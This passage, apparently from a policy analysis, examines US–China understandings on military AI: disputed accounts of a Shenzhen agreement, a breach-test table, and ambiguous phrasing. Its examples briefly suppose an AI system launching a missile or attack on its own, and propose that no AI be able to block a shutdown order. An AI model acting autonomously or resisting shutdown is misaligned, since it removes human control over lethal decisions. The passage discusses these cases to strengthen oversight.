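The order of Xi's sentence on AI and his warning on Taiwan probably means little. The English version puts the AI sentence just before the warning, which might suggest a connection, but the Chinese version puts the warning first, with trade, drugs and migration in between.

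China had not publicly confirmed Bessent's account by early December, and Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Bessent could still be right, because Xi may have agreed in private and preferred not to commit publicly to limits on his armed forces. But only one side has published the understanding, so it is so far closer to the American statement on heavy missiles than to the cyber accord.

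### Applying the test

The table applies the question about breaches to the agreements that bear most directly on AI, with one possible act for each.

| Agreement | Possible act | Would both sides call it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 nuclear initiatives | One side returns nuclear artillery shells to service | Yes, though Moscow denied that it was bound |
| 2015 cyber accord | Spies steal a design and give it to a company | Yes, if anyone can prove the motive |
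| "Strategic stability", 2026 | Washington approves a large arms sale to Taiwan | No, only Beijing would |
| Lima pledge, 2024 | A computer launches a nuclear missile on its own | Yes |
| AI incident channel, 2026 | One side hides a serious incident | Unclear, because neither promised to report |
| Shenzhen, in Bessent's account | An AI system starts a major attack on its own | Washington would, but Beijing has published no such promise |

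An agreement can fail this test and still be useful. The Shanghai Communiqué fails it on arms sales, but its purpose was to postpone a dispute, and vague wording helps with that. An incident channel needs clearer wording because officials would use it when they had only hours to act and no time to argue about what the text meant. An agreement that passes the test may still not work, since both sides may agree on what a breach is but have no means of detecting one.

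### Ambiguity and endorsement

Rivals can keep political values out of an agreement by describing an act clearly and leaving only the reasons for it vague. Biden and Xi could agree that a human should decide whether to use nuclear weapons without sharing a view of the state. But when the agreed phrase is itself a principle, each government can interpret it according to its own values and claim that the other accepted that interpretation.

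The two sides have already interpreted the September agreement differently, although in it the two governments promised only to exchange views and set up a channel. China Economic Net's *共促全球人工智能健康有序发展* (2026), a commentary published days later, presented the dialogue as a way for the two countries to build rules for global governance, which Washington opposes. It also argued that technology and trade barriers hold back both countries' AI industries. The White House also gave its own interpretation, though with much less at stake, when it announced that Xi had accepted the term "super intelligence".

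The word "benefits" gives some support to Beijing's reading and fits the emphasis on development in its May announcement, Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A dialogue on benefits could easily include access to chips. American negotiators who wanted to discuss only catastrophic risks should have kept the word out, or at least defined it.

"Human control" has not caused the same trouble so far, because the phrase is attributed to Xi and commits only him. If a joint text used it without defining it, Beijing could cite American support for whatever kind of control it preferred. The two governments could prevent most of that by tying the phrase to a specific commitment, for example that no AI system would be able to block a shutdown order from the people responsible for it.

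They could treat incident warnings the same way. Each might promise to tell the other within 24 hours of learning that an AI system operating from its territory had disrupted the other's hospitals, power or water supply. Because the deadline would run from when the government found out, a case like OpenAI's would not count as a breach merely because the company was slow to notice. Each government could then publish its own reasons separately. Washington might write about protecting patients and Beijing about sovereignty, but both would know what they had to report and when.
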